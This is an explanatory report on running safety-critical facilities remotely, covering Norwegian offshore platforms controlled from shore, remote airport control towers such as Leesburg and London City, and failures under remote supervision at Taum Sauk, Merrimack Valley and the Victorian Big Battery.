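Equinor, then called Statoil, had started with an easier case, the Valemon platform, which produces gas and light oil about 160 kilometres from land. Valemon has living quarters but is usually unstaffed. Offshore Engineer's *Valemon remote control operation room opens* reports that the onshore control room opened at Sandsli in Bergen on 9 November 2017. The company said that most of its production would still come from large staffed platforms and that it would gain experience at Valemon before considering other small platforms.

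Gjert Gjertsen of Statoil had presented the plan a year earlier, in *Remote operation of Valemon* (Gjertsen, 2016). A maintenance team of 17 would spend 14 days on board, and the platform would then be empty for 28 days. Two operators would be on duty at Sandsli day and night. Signals would travel over two permanently active routes, and the plant would shut down automatically if it lost communication with the operators. More than 150 cameras would replace some of the checks that a field operator normally makes on foot. The neighbouring staffed platform, Kvitebjørn, would approve work permits and help in emergencies, so Statoil was dividing the control room's work between Sandsli and Kvitebjørn.

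An automatic shutdown suits a platform that is often empty, because nobody could reach the controls in time. But it also stops production whenever the link fails, even if there is no emergency, so the owner has good reason to pay for the second route.

Gjertsen also worried that the operators at Sandsli might have too little to do, and listed the possibility of expanding their control room as an advantage. By 2026 they were also controlling a floating wind farm. An audit that March found five non-conformities, including inadequate monitoring of the alarm systems, according to Havtil (2026). Havtil's Norwegian report says that Equinor had not counted the wind farm's alarms together with the platform's, so it did not know how many alarms its operators faced in total. Some of the platform's alarm texts had mixed Norwegian and English since 2015, although they were required to be in Norwegian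 only. A review had pointed this out in 2016.

Once a control room is on land, it is easy to add work, because a new facility needs only another connection and some more screens. But the operators then have to divide the same amount of attention among more facilities. Permission to run one platform remotely should therefore list what else the same operators may run, and the owner should review the permission when that list changes.

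Total, the French company that first planned the Martin Linge field, wanted to go further than Valemon, with a staffed platform that had nobody in its offshore control room. After an audit in 2014, Havtil described this concept as new to the Norwegian shelf. Ivar Aasen put it into practice before Martin Linge, which received approval to start only in May 2021, by then under Equinor. The approval covered an onshore control room, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Equinor granted approval for North Sea Martin Linge platform start-up* (2021).

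In June 2026 the regulator ordered Equinor to reduce the number of alarms in Martin Linge's central control room because there were too many for operators to notice and deal with in the time that safe operation requires (Havtil, 2026). In May it had issued a similar order for Johan Sverdrup (Havtil, 2026), a much larger field that had no onshore control room when Reuters reported on it in 2020, so operating from shore cannot be the whole explanation. But remote operators have fewer other ways to find out what is wrong, so the same number of alarms may do more harm in an onshore control room.

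The Martin Linge order also shows how long a known fault can last. In March 2023 Equinor told the regulator that it had met the earlier requirements on alarms and would close a remaining exemption that year. It then extended the exemption five times, most recently to December 2026. In 2024 the union SAFE complained of a similar problem in *Bekymringsmelding vedr IO*, a letter about how Equinor's offshore and onshore staff work together. It wrote that the regulator had repeated observations from four earlier audits, even after issuing an order, and concluded that the regulator's follow-up was not effective enough. This is a reason for caution about the Ivar Aasen consent, which relied on the platform's operator to make the correction as promised.

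### Yggdrasil: remote from the first day

Aker BP's next project, Yggdrasil, skips the period of offshore control. It is a group of fields in the North Sea with three new platforms, which the company will run from a control room in Stavanger. Offshore Energy reports that first production is expected in 2027. The topside of one platform, Hugin B, left the shipyard for the area on 6 July 2026, according to Offshore Engineer's *Hugin B Platform Topside En Route to North Sea Development* (2026).

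Two of the platforms, Munin and Hugin B, will normally have nobody on board. The third, Hugin A, has living quarters and will have a crew for the first few years. After that, Aker BP hopes to leave it empty for four weeks out of six. Staff on Hugin A can monitor the field, but staff in Stavanger will normally do all the monitoring and control. These details come from Havtil (2026), the regulator's report on its May 2026 audit, which is the best public account of how the preparations are going.

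Automation plays a much larger part here than at Ivar Aasen. The auditors counted about 1,800 automated sequences, most of them for operating wells. Each sequence carries out a series of steps after a single command, a method the company calls "One Button Startup". Two operators in Stavanger are eventually to run the whole area and deal with faults and emergencies.

Aker BP was testing the sequences in a simulator, which the auditors considered useful for finding errors early. But it had tested them only one at a time, and had set no criteria for running several in parallel, when the same operators have to follow them all. The company had also explained most of its design rules to the auditors orally, for example that sequences should be short and able to return the plant to a safe state. The regulator found a breach because nobody could check the sequences afterwards against rules that the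 company had not written down.

The evidence about the operators' workload was no stronger. A 2025 company analysis found that the job could be mentally demanding and could give operators conflicting tasks, even though it assumed that all the new digital tools would work as intended. A 2024 review of the control room hardly considered those tools and called for a new review, which Aker BP planned to carry out once the platforms were in operation. By then the company will have built the room and settled the staffing, so a finding that two operators are too few would be expensive to act on.

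The control room shares an open area with support staff, and the partition between them does not block sound, so the auditors could clearly hear conversations from next door. Safety representatives had taken part early in the room's design but had not assessed how all the new systems together would affect the operators. The regulator recorded their lack of involvement as another breach.

The auditors also looked at what happens when power or communication fails, since Yggdrasil depends on land for both. Aker BP told them that its process shutdown functions do not rely on the ordinary control system, much as a storage tank's float switch works independently. The auditors still found a non-conformity in the Emergency Disconnect Function, but the regulator withheld the details. The company had until 31 August 2026 to say how it would correct the four breaches, according to Havtil (2026).

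People will still visit the empty platforms for maintenance, and their safety needs separate planning. The shipbuilder Ulstein says their main escape route from Munin will be a gangway to a ship. A separate audit covering Munin and its support vessel found six non-conformities, including ones about the criterion for losing an evacuation route and the plans for ensuring that staff are competent before work begins offshore (Havtil, 2026).

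When Ivar Aasen's control room moved ashore in 2019, experienced operators had already run the plant from on board for two years and could have gone back to doing so that same evening. Yggdrasil will open without this advantage, and the simulator has to replace much of that experience. *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations for the Minister* describes Aker BP's still larger ambitions for the area, which include sharing data with its suppliers' experts and AI agents and, in the long term, "a high degree of autonomous operations". A cautious next step would be to run the fields from Stavanger for a period with a full crew on Hugin A, and to finish the postponed review of the control room before reducing that crew.

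## Airport control towers: one remote system in service, one withdrawn

An airport controller gives pilots permission to taxi, take off and land, mainly by looking out of the tower window and talking on the radio. A controller working elsewhere therefore needs a view of the airport and a radio link to pilots. Both have to keep working while aircraft are approaching, because a tower, unlike a telescope, cannot simply shut down.

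Sweden put its first remote tower into service in 2015, with equipment from the Swedish company Saab. Another Saab system handled traffic at Leesburg, Virginia, from 2018. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, ended that service in 2023, even though the service had met all its safety targets.

### How screens replace the window

London City Airport's controllers work 115 kilometres from its runway, at Swanwick in Hampshire. NATS, the company that provides the service, describes the equipment in its announcement *London City is first major airport controlled by remote digital tower*. Sixteen cameras and sensors on a 50-metre mast feed 14 screens at Swanwick, and steerable cameras that magnify up to 30 times replace binoculars. Controllers can display an aircraft's call sign, height and speed beside its image.

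Controllers still issue the same clearances by radio, but the airport looks and sounds different to them. The screens compress the 360-degree view from the mast into 225 degrees, and the picture arrives up to a second late. Many controllers told NATS that hearing engines start and stop had been an almost unconscious cue, so NATS plays live airfield sound in the control room.

*Guidance Material on remote aerodrome traffic services* (2023), from EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, recommends deciding what controllers need to see and then testing whether they can see it at dawn, in daylight, at dusk and in the dark. A test might require them to detect an aircraft of a certain size five nautical miles out and follow it until it has left the runway. The guidance does not require an exact copy of the view from a tower. Having two eyes helps people judge depth only up to about six metres.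 Beyond that they rely on cues such as relative size and motion, which a flat screen can show, so EASA rejects the common worry that controllers using screens will lose depth perception.

### Frozen images and broken links

A frozen screen can be harder to notice than a blank one. If the picture freezes while the runway is empty, the runway will still look empty after a vehicle drives onto it. Designers can have the camera timestamp each frame and set an alarm to sound when the timestamps stop advancing. The check has to cover the whole route from camera to screen, because it would miss any fault that occurs after the point where the timestamps are read.

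When controllers lose the video feed, they can stop departures and tell arriving pilots to break off the landing, wait or divert. This requires a radio that still works when the cameras fail. EU law also requires providers to have contingency plans for serious disruption, as the Swedish regulator pointed out in a comment to EASA.

If the whole tower stops working, another facility may take over part of its job. AviationPros' *Burbank Airport Tower Unstaffed Amid Air Traffic Control Staffing Issues* reports that the airport's conventional tower in California had no controllers for almost six hours one evening in October 2025. A regional radar centre took responsibility for the airspace. Pilots can still land and take off at an airport with an unstaffed tower by announcing their positions to each other on a shared frequency, but no controller is watching the runway.

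London City's pictures travel over several independent fibre links. A failure at a radar facility in Philadelphia in September 2026 shows why an owner must monitor the backup link too. According to AVweb's *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic*, the main circuit failed, and the FAA then found that construction work had cut the backup link. Flights to Philadelphia and Newark stopped. A remote tower with two links could fail in the same way.

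### From shadow mode to a closed tower

The remote tower for Örnsköldsvik, a regional airport in northern Sweden, came after a series of simulations and shadow-mode trials, with the trials run alongside a working tower. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's air traffic research partnership, reports that safety was maintained in normal and degraded conditions.

The installed system passed its site acceptance test in February 2013 and underwent formal certification testing from the middle of that year until December, according to Future Airport. The Swedish regulator aimed to license it in January 2014. It did not approve the system until the end of October, after LFV, the state-owned air traffic provider, had submitted more than 250 reports and other documents, according to LFV's *Remote Tower Services*. The delay did not leave the airport without a service, because the airport did not depend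 on the new system during the review.

Remote control began on 21 April 2015 from a centre in Sundsvall, more than 100 kilometres from the airport. The first regular flight landed at 2:05 p.m. carrying LFV's chairman, according to AIN's *Sweden's LFV Inaugurates First 'Remote Tower' Operations* (2015). LFV's *RTS* gives about 3,000 operating hours for the first year, or roughly eight hours a day.

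London City is a much busier airport and shows more clearly how control moves from the old tower to the new one. The mast was finished in 2019, and tests and live trials followed. On the evening of Friday 22 January 2021, controllers in the old tower cleared their last departure. Engineers made checks through the night and could decide at several points to go back to the old tower. The airport opened on Saturday morning with controllers working from Swanwick. It planned to redevelop the old tower's site, which would end the option of going back.

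Traffic was very low at first because of the pandemic, which a manager at the airport said had helped the controllers learn the system. A year after the public launch, the airport was handling up to 180 rotations a day, each an arrival and a departure, according to International Airport Review's *A look back on London City's digital ATC tower one year on*. In normal times, an airport owner could get a similar benefit by restricting the number of flights for the first few months.

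### The trial at Leesburg

Leesburg Executive Airport had no control tower when the town agreed in March 2015 to become a test site. It has one runway and five flight schools and is near Washington's Dulles International Airport. The FAA brought in a mobile tower, a temporary control room with windows, to handle traffic or serve as a backup during the early tests.

| Phase | Date | Who controlled the traffic | Purpose |
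|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autumn 2016 | Controllers in the mobile tower | Compare the screens with the view while the remote system had no authority |
| 2 | Summer 2017 | Mostly controllers at the screens, with the mobile tower staffed as a backup | Test live control, with up to six aircraft at once |
| 3a | From June 2018 | Controllers at the screens, with the mobile tower unstaffed | Provide a regular service |
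| 3b | Spring and June 2019 | Controllers at the screens | Combine control positions, then test failures of the equipment |

By the end of May 2021, the remote system had handled more than 47,000 take-offs, landings and other traffic operations in over 3,000 hours of regular service. FAA observers had watched for more than 1,000 hours. One of the targets was to have no serious near-collisions in the air caused by the way the screens showed distances. Controllers had filed over 290 reports of notable events. The FAA investigated one minor case in depth and concluded that it did not breach a target.

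These figures come from documents attached to *Operational Viability Decision for Saab, Inc., Remote Tower System* (Vincent), the FAA memo of September 2021 that accepted the service. The same documents show that the control room was on airport property until October 2019. It then moved just outside the boundary, and the mobile tower handled traffic until April 2021. Most of the record therefore covers controllers working from screens on site and provides little evidence about long-distance links. The mobile tower period also interrupted the remote service, which the town later described as continuous since 2018.

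Vincent, the FAA's vice president for air traffic services, found the system "operationally viable" within narrow limits. Other airports could use it without radar only if they had a single runway no longer than 5,500 feet and a basic category of controlled airspace. The FAA had identified judging the spacing between aircraft as a medium-level risk, so special local procedures had to stay in force. For example, when aircraft were approaching from opposite sides, the controller could not let the second one turn towards the runway until its pilot had reported seeing the first. Pilots therefore took on part of a judgement that the controller might otherwise have made by looking out of the window.

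The memo also stated that it did not approve the design. Approval would need a separate decision, and the technical requirements for that decision were not yet finished.

### The approval that Leesburg never got

The FAA released its technical requirements and a draft approval procedure in February 2022, more than three years after regular service began. FAA's *Plan and Schedule for System Design Approval of Remote Tower Systems* (2023), a report to Congress, explains what the agency wanted to know. Its reviewers asked Saab for several kinds of analysis, including these:

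- A failure modes and effects analysis goes through the parts and asks what would happen if each one failed. For a camera, the answer might be a black screen or an old picture.
- A fault tree starts with a dangerous result, such as an aircraft missing from the display, and works backwards to every combination of faults that could cause it.
- A common mode analysis looks for one cause that could defeat several protections together, such as a power supply shared by the main and backup displays.

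Saab had trouble producing this evidence because, according to the FAA, it had developed the system ad hoc. Many of the required documents did not exist, including requirements for purchased components, and Saab was trying to reconstruct them. Saab reported that auditors had found it compliant with some European standards, but the FAA said it had not received the data to confirm this.

On 7 February 2023, Saab wrote that it would no longer seek approval for the Leesburg system and would study what the rules meant for a future product (Gerry, 2023, *FAA System Design Approval of Saab Remote Tower System*). It asked the FAA to consider a limited approval so that the existing service could continue. Two weeks later, the FAA told the airport that air traffic control there would end on 14 June.

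Saab said the tower had run since 2018 "without any errors or outages", in a statement carried by Aviation Week's *FAA Plans To Stop Operating Model Remote Tower*. It blamed the new certification process, under which it saw no reasonable way to get the system approved. The FAA told the town that it "had no role in that decision", according to General Aviation News' *Town lobbies to save ATC services at KJYO* (2023). Both accounts are incomplete, because Saab withdrew the application and the FAA decided that a system without a pending application could not stay in service.

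According to the Town of Leesburg's *Leesburg Executive Airport Air Traffic Control Talking Points*, traffic had grown by 47 per cent in three years and the town knew of no safety incidents attributable to the system. The town had received no warning of the cancellation. It had postponed building a conventional tower because it expected the FAA to certify the remote one, although the FAA had not yet done so. However, the Town of Leesburg's *History of the Remote Tower Program at Leesburg Executive Airport* records that in 2020 a federal programme that pays for controllers had accepted the airport for a conventional tower, because the programme had no remote option.

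### What the good record could not show

The trial produced good evidence that controllers could manage Leesburg's traffic from screens in the conditions they met there. But a software fault that made one screen repeat an old picture once in ten years would probably not have appeared in the trial's record. An engineer who knows how the software handles old frames can look for such a fault directly. A later section covers the statistical question of how much a longer record would prove.

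The FAA raised this kind of objection after Saab stopped providing design evidence. The agency said it could not rule out "false or misleading information" on the screens and called continued use an unacceptable risk, though it had not found such a fault. The failure tests of June 2019 were also useful evidence, but could cover only the failures the testers had thought to create.

Design documents cannot show whether a tired controller will notice a small aircraft against a dark hillside, so the FAA also needed the trial. An owner needs both the design documents and trial results before giving up on-site control.

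NBAA (2023), the American business aviation association, urged the FAA not to let "a quest for perfection" get in the way of the remote tower. It had taken part in the risk assessments and said they found no safety problems. Its strongest argument was that closing the tower with no replacement would leave a busy airport without controllers. That might have been more dangerous than an unproven design. The FAA also planned to keep the system running for almost four more months, which suggests that it did not think the danger was immediate.

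The FAA eventually supplied another mobile tower, which opened on 22 June 2023 (Hughes, 2023, *Virginia's Leesburg Moving On from Its Remote Air Traffic Control Tower*). The airport had until 2028 to build a permanent tower, at a cost of up to $16 million. The mobile tower let controllers see the airfield through a window again, which made the safety argument for keeping the remote system much weaker. The town still faced a cost, which could have been smaller if the FAA had set the design requirements before the airport came to depend on the remote system.

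The FAA drew a similar conclusion and stopped choosing individual airports as sites for evaluating suppliers' systems. It required future applicants to test at its technical centre in Atlantic City instead. It had also halted tests of another company's system at Fort Collins, Colorado, because evaluators found significant deficiencies in the first phase. Stopping was much easier there because the airport had not yet begun controlling its traffic remotely.

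### One controller for several airports

A remote centre saves more money if one controller can handle several quiet airports. In November 2014 the Norwegian airport company Avinor tested this in Bodø with two airfields in the Lofoten Islands, one of them the heliport at Værøy. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the test was a shadow-mode trial of a flight information service, whose staff tell pilots about traffic and weather but do not give clearances. The German and Swedish air traffic providers had run two other multi-airport exercises that summer.

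Two flights may seldom need attention at the same time during a shadow trial at small airfields, but simulator users can create that situation as often as they like. LFV designed a simulation in which one controller handled both Örnsköldsvik and Sundsvall.

The more airports a controller handles at once, the more often flights at different airports will need attention at the same time. As a rough calculation, suppose each airport has four flights an hour, each flight needs the controller's full attention for three minutes, and flights at the same airport don't overlap. Each airport then takes up a fifth of the controller's time. If flights at different airports arrive independently, two airports will need attention at once for about 2.4 minutes an hour. With three airports, at least two will need it at once for about 6.2 minutes an hour. Careful scheduling can reduce the overlap, but a delayed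 flight can bring it back.

EASA recommends starting with one airport per controller, although it says researchers have already run validation exercises with three airports at once. It also suggests having a supervisor who can move an airport to another desk when the workload rises. EASA says controllers can safely stay qualified at three airports, but it does not say they can handle all three at once. IFATCA (2025), the international controllers' federation, says no employer should require controllers to serve more than one airport at a time. There is a similar dispute over one operator supervising several reactors.

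### Remote towers in 2025 and 2026

European providers have expanded remote control beyond single small airports. LFV opened a second centre, in Stockholm, in June 2021. It connected Kiruna first and Åre Östersund that December, and Umeå and Malmö were to follow.

In the United States, the FAA has replaced the name "remote tower" with "digital tower", because the control room can be at the airport. dpa-AFX's *FAA Deploys First Digital Air Traffic Control Towers In Florida And Alaska* (2026) reports the FAA's announcement that the country's first digital towers were operational at Bartow, Florida, and Kenai, Alaska, with five more airports to follow. The agency said years of testing in Atlantic City and elsewhere had helped it set standards and ensure that the systems met them. But FAA's *Digital Tower (DT) Systems*, the agency's page for suppliers, still calls the technology "proposed" and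 lists no system with the design approval that Leesburg's lacked.

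## Three failures under remote supervision: a reservoir, a gas network and a battery

When the FAA closed the remote tower at Leesburg, it said it could not rule out misleading information on the controllers' screens. Remote operators at the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri had such information on their screens in December 2005, and they pumped water into a reservoir until it overflowed and its bank gave way. Two later accidents under remote supervision involved different failures. In Massachusetts in 2018, a distant monitoring centre received alarms about high gas pressure but could not operate the valves. In Australia in 2021, a large battery unit caught fire before its data had reached the people meant to monitor it.

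### How Taum Sauk worked

Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage power plant. When demand for electricity is low, usually at night, two machines pump water from a lower reservoir to an upper one on a flattened mountaintop. When demand is high, the water runs back down through the same machines, which can generate 450 megawatts. The plant began commercial operation in 1963. In 2005, AmerenUE owned it, an electricity company based about 90 miles away in St. Louis.

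Staff in two distant control rooms ran the plant. Those in St. Louis decided when to pump and when to generate, and operators at Bagnell Dam, another AmerenUE site, started and stopped the machines over a microwave link. Both rooms displayed the reservoir's level. Nobody was on site during the nightly filling to make sure it did not overflow, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*.

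The job was to pump water into a reservoir that held about 5.4 million cubic metres. A ring-shaped bank of rock about two kilometres long enclosed the water. A concrete wall ten feet (three metres) high stood on top of the bank, and AmerenUE routinely stored water six to eight feet up this wall.

The reservoir had no spillway, a channel that lets surplus water escape without damage, so only the level instruments could prevent an overflow. RIZZO, the owner's engineering consultant, presumed that the designers had left out the spillway because no river flows into the reservoir and its only water comes from the pumps and the rain.

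The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licensed the plant, appointed three engineers to find the technical causes of the breach. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, compared the design with Cabin Creek in Colorado, a pumped-storage plant of the same period whose upper reservoir also lacked a spillway. Cabin Creek's operators once overfilled that reservoir too, but its bank was less steep and its rock was cleaner and better compacted, and it survived.

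### New instruments in 2004

In the autumn of 2004, AmerenUE covered the inside of the reservoir with a plastic liner to stop leaks and replaced all the level instruments. The old instruments were bolted to the concrete. To avoid bolt holes in the liner, the company mounted the pipes containing the new sensors on two steel cables fixed only at the top and bottom of the reservoir. The installation contractor warned in October that the planned anchoring was inadequate. The design firm then drew a new version, but it did not fit the site, and AmerenUE changed it again during installation.

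The new sensors measured the pressure of the water above them, and a controller used it to calculate the level. If a sensor moves up by three feet, it has three feet less water above it, so the calculated level is three feet too low. Each sensor hung on a cable fixed to the top of the wall, so a pipe that bent sideways pulled its sensor upwards. The controller averaged three sensors, which helped if one of them broke but not if the supports they shared came loose.

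The controller was supposed to stop the pumps when the calculated level reached a set height. As a backup, AmerenUE installed two metal probes near the top of the wall. Water touching a probe would complete an electrical circuit and stop the pumps. The probes did not depend on the pressure sensors, and Hendron and colleagues considered them a good idea in principle.

At first either probe could stop the pumps. The lower one was at an elevation of 1,596.0 feet and the upper one at 1,596.2. Two weeks after the plant returned to service, the lower probe stopped a pump when the sensors showed the water at only 1,595.0 feet. The next day, an outside engineer added a delay so that a probe had to stay wet for a minute before the pumps would stop. In February 2005 he changed the logic so that both probes had to be wet to stop the pumps, so a fault in either one would disable the backup. He later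 said he did this to be consistent with a change to the probes at the bottom of the reservoir.

Someone also raised the probes. A drawing from December 2004 shows them at 1,596.7 and 1,596.9 feet, but in September 2005 staff found them at about 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet. Hendron and colleagues could not establish when or why they were moved.

The bank had settled unevenly, leaving 33 sections of the wall lower than the upper probe, so water would pour over them before it reached the probe. The lowest section reached only 1,597.0 feet. The probe heights looked safe to anyone standing beside the probes, because the wall there reached about 1,598 feet, four inches above the upper probe. AmerenUE's own staff had measured the lowest section on 6 November 2004, two days before they recorded the intended heights of the probes.

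The new instruments also removed a safety margin that nobody had known about. The old gauge had sunk about a foot along with the wall, so AmerenUE believes that when it read 1,596 feet, the water was really at 1,595. The new instruments were correct at first, and the company kept 1,596 as the normal maximum, so the water now came within a foot of the lowest section of wall.

FERC staff had reviewed the plans for the liner twice without comment and classed the work as maintenance. In December 2004 AmerenUE sent the staff a survey of the dam's crest and the drawing of the probes. A reviewer who compared the two might have noticed how close the probes were to the top of the wall, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

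### Eleven weeks of warnings

On 25 September 2005, during wind and rain from the remnants of Hurricane Rita, people at the site saw water going over the reservoir wall. An internal email compared it to Niagara Falls. The plant then generated electricity to lower the water level.

Two days later the air was calm and the display gave 1,596 feet. The plant superintendent and a colleague drove up to the reservoir, noticed wet patches on the wall and climbed onto their vehicle to look over it. The water was within four inches of the top. One of the three sensors differed from the others by about a foot, so staff removed it from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result. These adjustments brought the display closer to the real level that day, but the pipes could still move.

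In early October, staff found that the pipes had come loose from their cables and were bowing outwards by at least five feet, which they understood made the readings too low. On 7 October they lowered the automatic stop for the last pump from 1,596 to 1,594 feet "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", as one of them wrote. This allowed for about two more feet of error, but the error could be larger than that.

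A diver visited on 11 October and reported that AmerenUE could straighten the pipes if it made a new system to hold them down. By 23 November the company had all the materials but was having trouble scheduling the repair, and the diver might not have been available before the end of the year. The plant kept running in the meantime. Each extra foot of water gave the company more electricity to sell. The Southeast Missourian reports that the superintendent told police investigators he had felt pressure from his bosses after he ordered a lower water level.

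AmerenUE already had another way to check the sensors. A gauge in the power station measured the pressure in the pipe leading up to the reservoir, and staff could use its reading to work out the water level while the machines were idle. In the first three months of 2005, this gauge agreed closely with the reservoir sensors. On the morning of 13 December, after the pumps had stopped, the gauge reading implied a level of 1,595.9 feet, while the sensors showed 1,591.7. If AmerenUE had required a comparison of the two after each filling, it would have found an error of more than four feet almost a day before the breach.

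The operators' screens also showed signs of trouble. From August, the level readings were erratic whenever both pumps were running. Hendron and colleagues asked the operators in both control rooms whether they had seen anything unusual on their graphs, and all but one said no. That operator remembered the reading freezing once or twice until somebody reset it.

### The last filling

The pumps started late in the evening of 13 December. The times below come from Hendron and colleagues, whose text and chronology sometimes differ by a few minutes.

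1. At about 11:20 p.m., with both pumps running, the displayed level stopped rising for about twelve minutes. The water should have risen two feet in that time. The most likely explanation is that the sensors were moving up as fast as the water.
2. At about 4:40 a.m. the controller stopped one pump at a displayed level of 1,591.6 feet, as intended.
3. At about 5:07 the water probably reached 1,597.0 feet and began to flow over the lowest section of wall.
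4. At about 5:15 the operator at Bagnell Dam stopped the other pump by hand. St. Louis had told the operator to stop just before the automatic setting, and the display gave 1,593.7 feet.
5. At about the same time, the bank gave way. The overflow had been falling ten feet from the top of the wall onto loose rock, which it washed out from under the wall. The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes through a gap some 720 feet wide.
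6. At 5:38 the operator at Bagnell Dam logged abnormal readings, and at 5:40 told the superintendent. A minute later the local emergency service received a call about water on a highway.

The flood ran through a state park and a campground. It knocked a house off its foundation and injured three of the children inside, according to ENR's *Independent panel named to investigate Missouri reservoir failure*.

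Estimates of the highest water level range from about 1,597.4 to 1,597.9 feet. Hendron and colleagues think it was no higher than 1,597.7, because the upper probe did not stop the pump. The displayed level was therefore about four feet too low. With one pump running, the water rose a foot in 15 minutes, and that rate gives an estimate of how close each protection came to working.

| Protection | Setting (feet) | How far it was from preventing the overflow |
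|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop for the last pump | Displayed level of 1,594.0 | The display was 0.3 feet short. At that reading the real level would have been about 1,598, a foot above the lowest section of wall. |
| Probes as first installed | 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 | The water would have touched the lower probe about 15 minutes before the overflow began. |
| Probes as drawn in December 2004 | 1,596.7 and 1,596.9 | Both would have been wet about 90 seconds before the overflow. The one-minute delay would have left 30 seconds. |
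| Probes as found | 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 | The upper probe was 0.7 feet above the lowest section of wall and probably never got wet. |

The operator at Bagnell Dam therefore made no difference by stopping the pump a few minutes early, though the automatic stop would have come even later. The operator also received no alarm, because only the upper probe could trigger one. In normal practice, the lower probe triggers the alarm and the upper one stops the pump, which gives people a chance to act before the automatic stop.

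After the breach, investigators had the probes tested in muddy water, at different temperatures and with ice on them, and the probes worked every time. The company had also tested them successfully in 2004 by putting them in water. These tests showed that the probes could detect water, but not that the water would reach them before it reached the top of the wall. AmerenUE needed to compare the height of the probes with that of the lowest point of the wall, and to do so again whenever someone moved the probes.

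The tests also revealed a programming error. A change to the controller on 16 September 2005 had disconnected the probes from one of the two pumps. By luck, this was the pump the controller had already stopped at about 4:40.

The same project had installed both the sensors and the probes, and the people setting them did not take account of the lowest part of the wall. The two protections were therefore not independent, even though they used different physical principles, and an owner could not simply multiply their failure rates, a calculation that a later section examines. Hendron and colleagues objected that a one-foot margin made no sense when the people making key decisions did not know the height of the wall to the nearest foot. They concluded that a spillway large enough to carry the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure.

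### Whether someone on site would have noticed

A person at the reservoir would probably have prevented the breach if the job had included looking at the water. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because AmerenUE's staff had already caught the same fault by eye. People on site noticed the overflow of 25 September, and two days later the superintendent looked over the wall and discovered that the reading was wrong. Hendron and colleagues count the near absence of visual checks among the primary causes of the accident.

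An operator at a desk in the power station would have been much less useful, because the display there used readings from the same sensors. It was also dark outside. Someone who noticed the overflow only when it began would have had about eight minutes to stop the pump, and the water might have done too much damage by then.

A daily inspection would not have been enough either, unless someone acted on the result. The local staff had known about the loose pipes for ten weeks. They had the authority to lower the settings and did so, but the plant kept pumping every night with sensors they knew were unreliable. A stricter rule would have suspended remote filling of the reservoir until the pipes were repaired, or limited it to a level several feet below the top of the wall.

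### Merrimack Valley: alarms without control of the valves

The operators at Bagnell Dam could stop the pumps, but they were relying on a false reading. The monitoring centre for the gas network in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, received an accurate warning but could not control the equipment.

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts supplied homes there through low-pressure pipes, which received gas from high-pressure pipes through regulators. A regulator is a valve that opens when the pressure on the low side falls and closes when it rises. It measures that pressure through sensor lines, small tubes connected to the pipe it supplies.

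On 13 September 2018 the company was replacing an old cast-iron main. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates pipeline accidents, found that the company had abandoned the old main without first moving the sensor lines to the new one (NBC Boston, 2019). The pressure regulators were still measuring the old main, which no longer supplied anybody. As the pressure in an abandoned main falls, a regulator connected to it opens wider. The extra gas goes into the new main, where the sensor line cannot detect it, so the regulator keeps opening. The controller at Taum Sauk had the same problem and kept pumping because its sensors had moved.

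Fires and explosions began at about 4:00 p.m., according to NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018). The monitoring centre received high-pressure alarms but could only monitor the network, so someone in the area had to shut off the gas. The flow dropped after the Winthrop Avenue regulator station shut down at about 4:30 p.m., according to NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires, in Merrimack Valley* (2019). By then, high-pressure gas had been entering the network for at least half an hour.

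One person died and 22 others, including three firefighters, went to hospital. The gas damaged 131 buildings, including five homes that it destroyed, according to the NTSB's *Overpressurized Gas Distribution System Caused Explosions, Fires* (2019). NBC Boston reports that residents of Lawrence, Andover and North Andover had no heat or hot water for months, even in winter.

A gas network has no single site, so the nearest equivalent of an on-site operator is a technician at the regulator station, with a gauge on the new pipe and ready to close the valve. That person could probably have shut off the gas much sooner than 4:30 and reduced the harm. The evidence for this is weaker than at Taum Sauk, because nobody had caught the same fault this way before, and some fires might have started within minutes. People working on the pipes elsewhere would not have helped unless they knew where the sensor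 lines were. Workers in the area carried out the abandonment of the old main, and their presence did not prevent the accident.

The monitoring centre might also have saved time if it had been able to close the station remotely. But a false alarm could then lead the centre to cut off gas to thousands of homes, and someone would have to check that each one was safe before turning the gas back on. An owner who decides against remote valves for this reason still needs somebody near enough to shut the station by hand.

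The NTSB gave more weight to the planning of the work than to the monitoring centre. It blamed weak engineering management for the accident and named inadequate overpressure protection as a contributing factor. An independent shut-off device would have needed its own sensor line to the new pipe.

In November 2018, before completing its investigation, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations on how companies plan and review gas projects. During the response, the company had not followed its own emergency procedures or given officials timely information, which made the firefighters' work harder. The NTSB also recommended that NiSource, the parent company, revise its training for large emergencies so that responders get information in time, and that Massachusetts write guidance on how emergency services should communicate during them.

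### The Victorian Big Battery: power before data

The Victorian Big Battery near Geelong in Australia consists of 212 Tesla Megapacks, battery units the size of shipping containers. On 30 July 2021, one of the Megapacks caught fire while contractors were still commissioning the site. Energy Safe Victoria, the state safety regulator, describes the fire in its *Statement of Technical Findings* (2021).

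The liquid cooling system in one Megapack leaked, and the coolant caused a short circuit and a fire in an electronic component. The heat set off thermal runaway in the adjacent battery compartment, meaning that its cells produced heat faster than they could lose it. The fire spread to a neighbouring Megapack and destroyed both. It took until the afternoon of 2 August to bring the fire under control, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Fire hits construction of 300MW Victorian Big Battery in Australia* (2021).

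Operators at the control facility received no alarm. A new Megapack needed 24 hours to connect all its data to the site's control system, but this one had been in service for only 13 hours when the contractors turned a key lock to take it out of service. They did not need it for the next tests. They used the lock correctly, and no rule required them to wait for the data to connect.

The key lock turned off more than they needed it to. It shut down the telemetry, the cooling system and the battery's protection, including a controller that could have fired a small explosive charge to disconnect the faulty part. A battery still contains its energy when it is switched off, so turning the key did not make the unit safe. It also removed the means of detecting and containing a fault.

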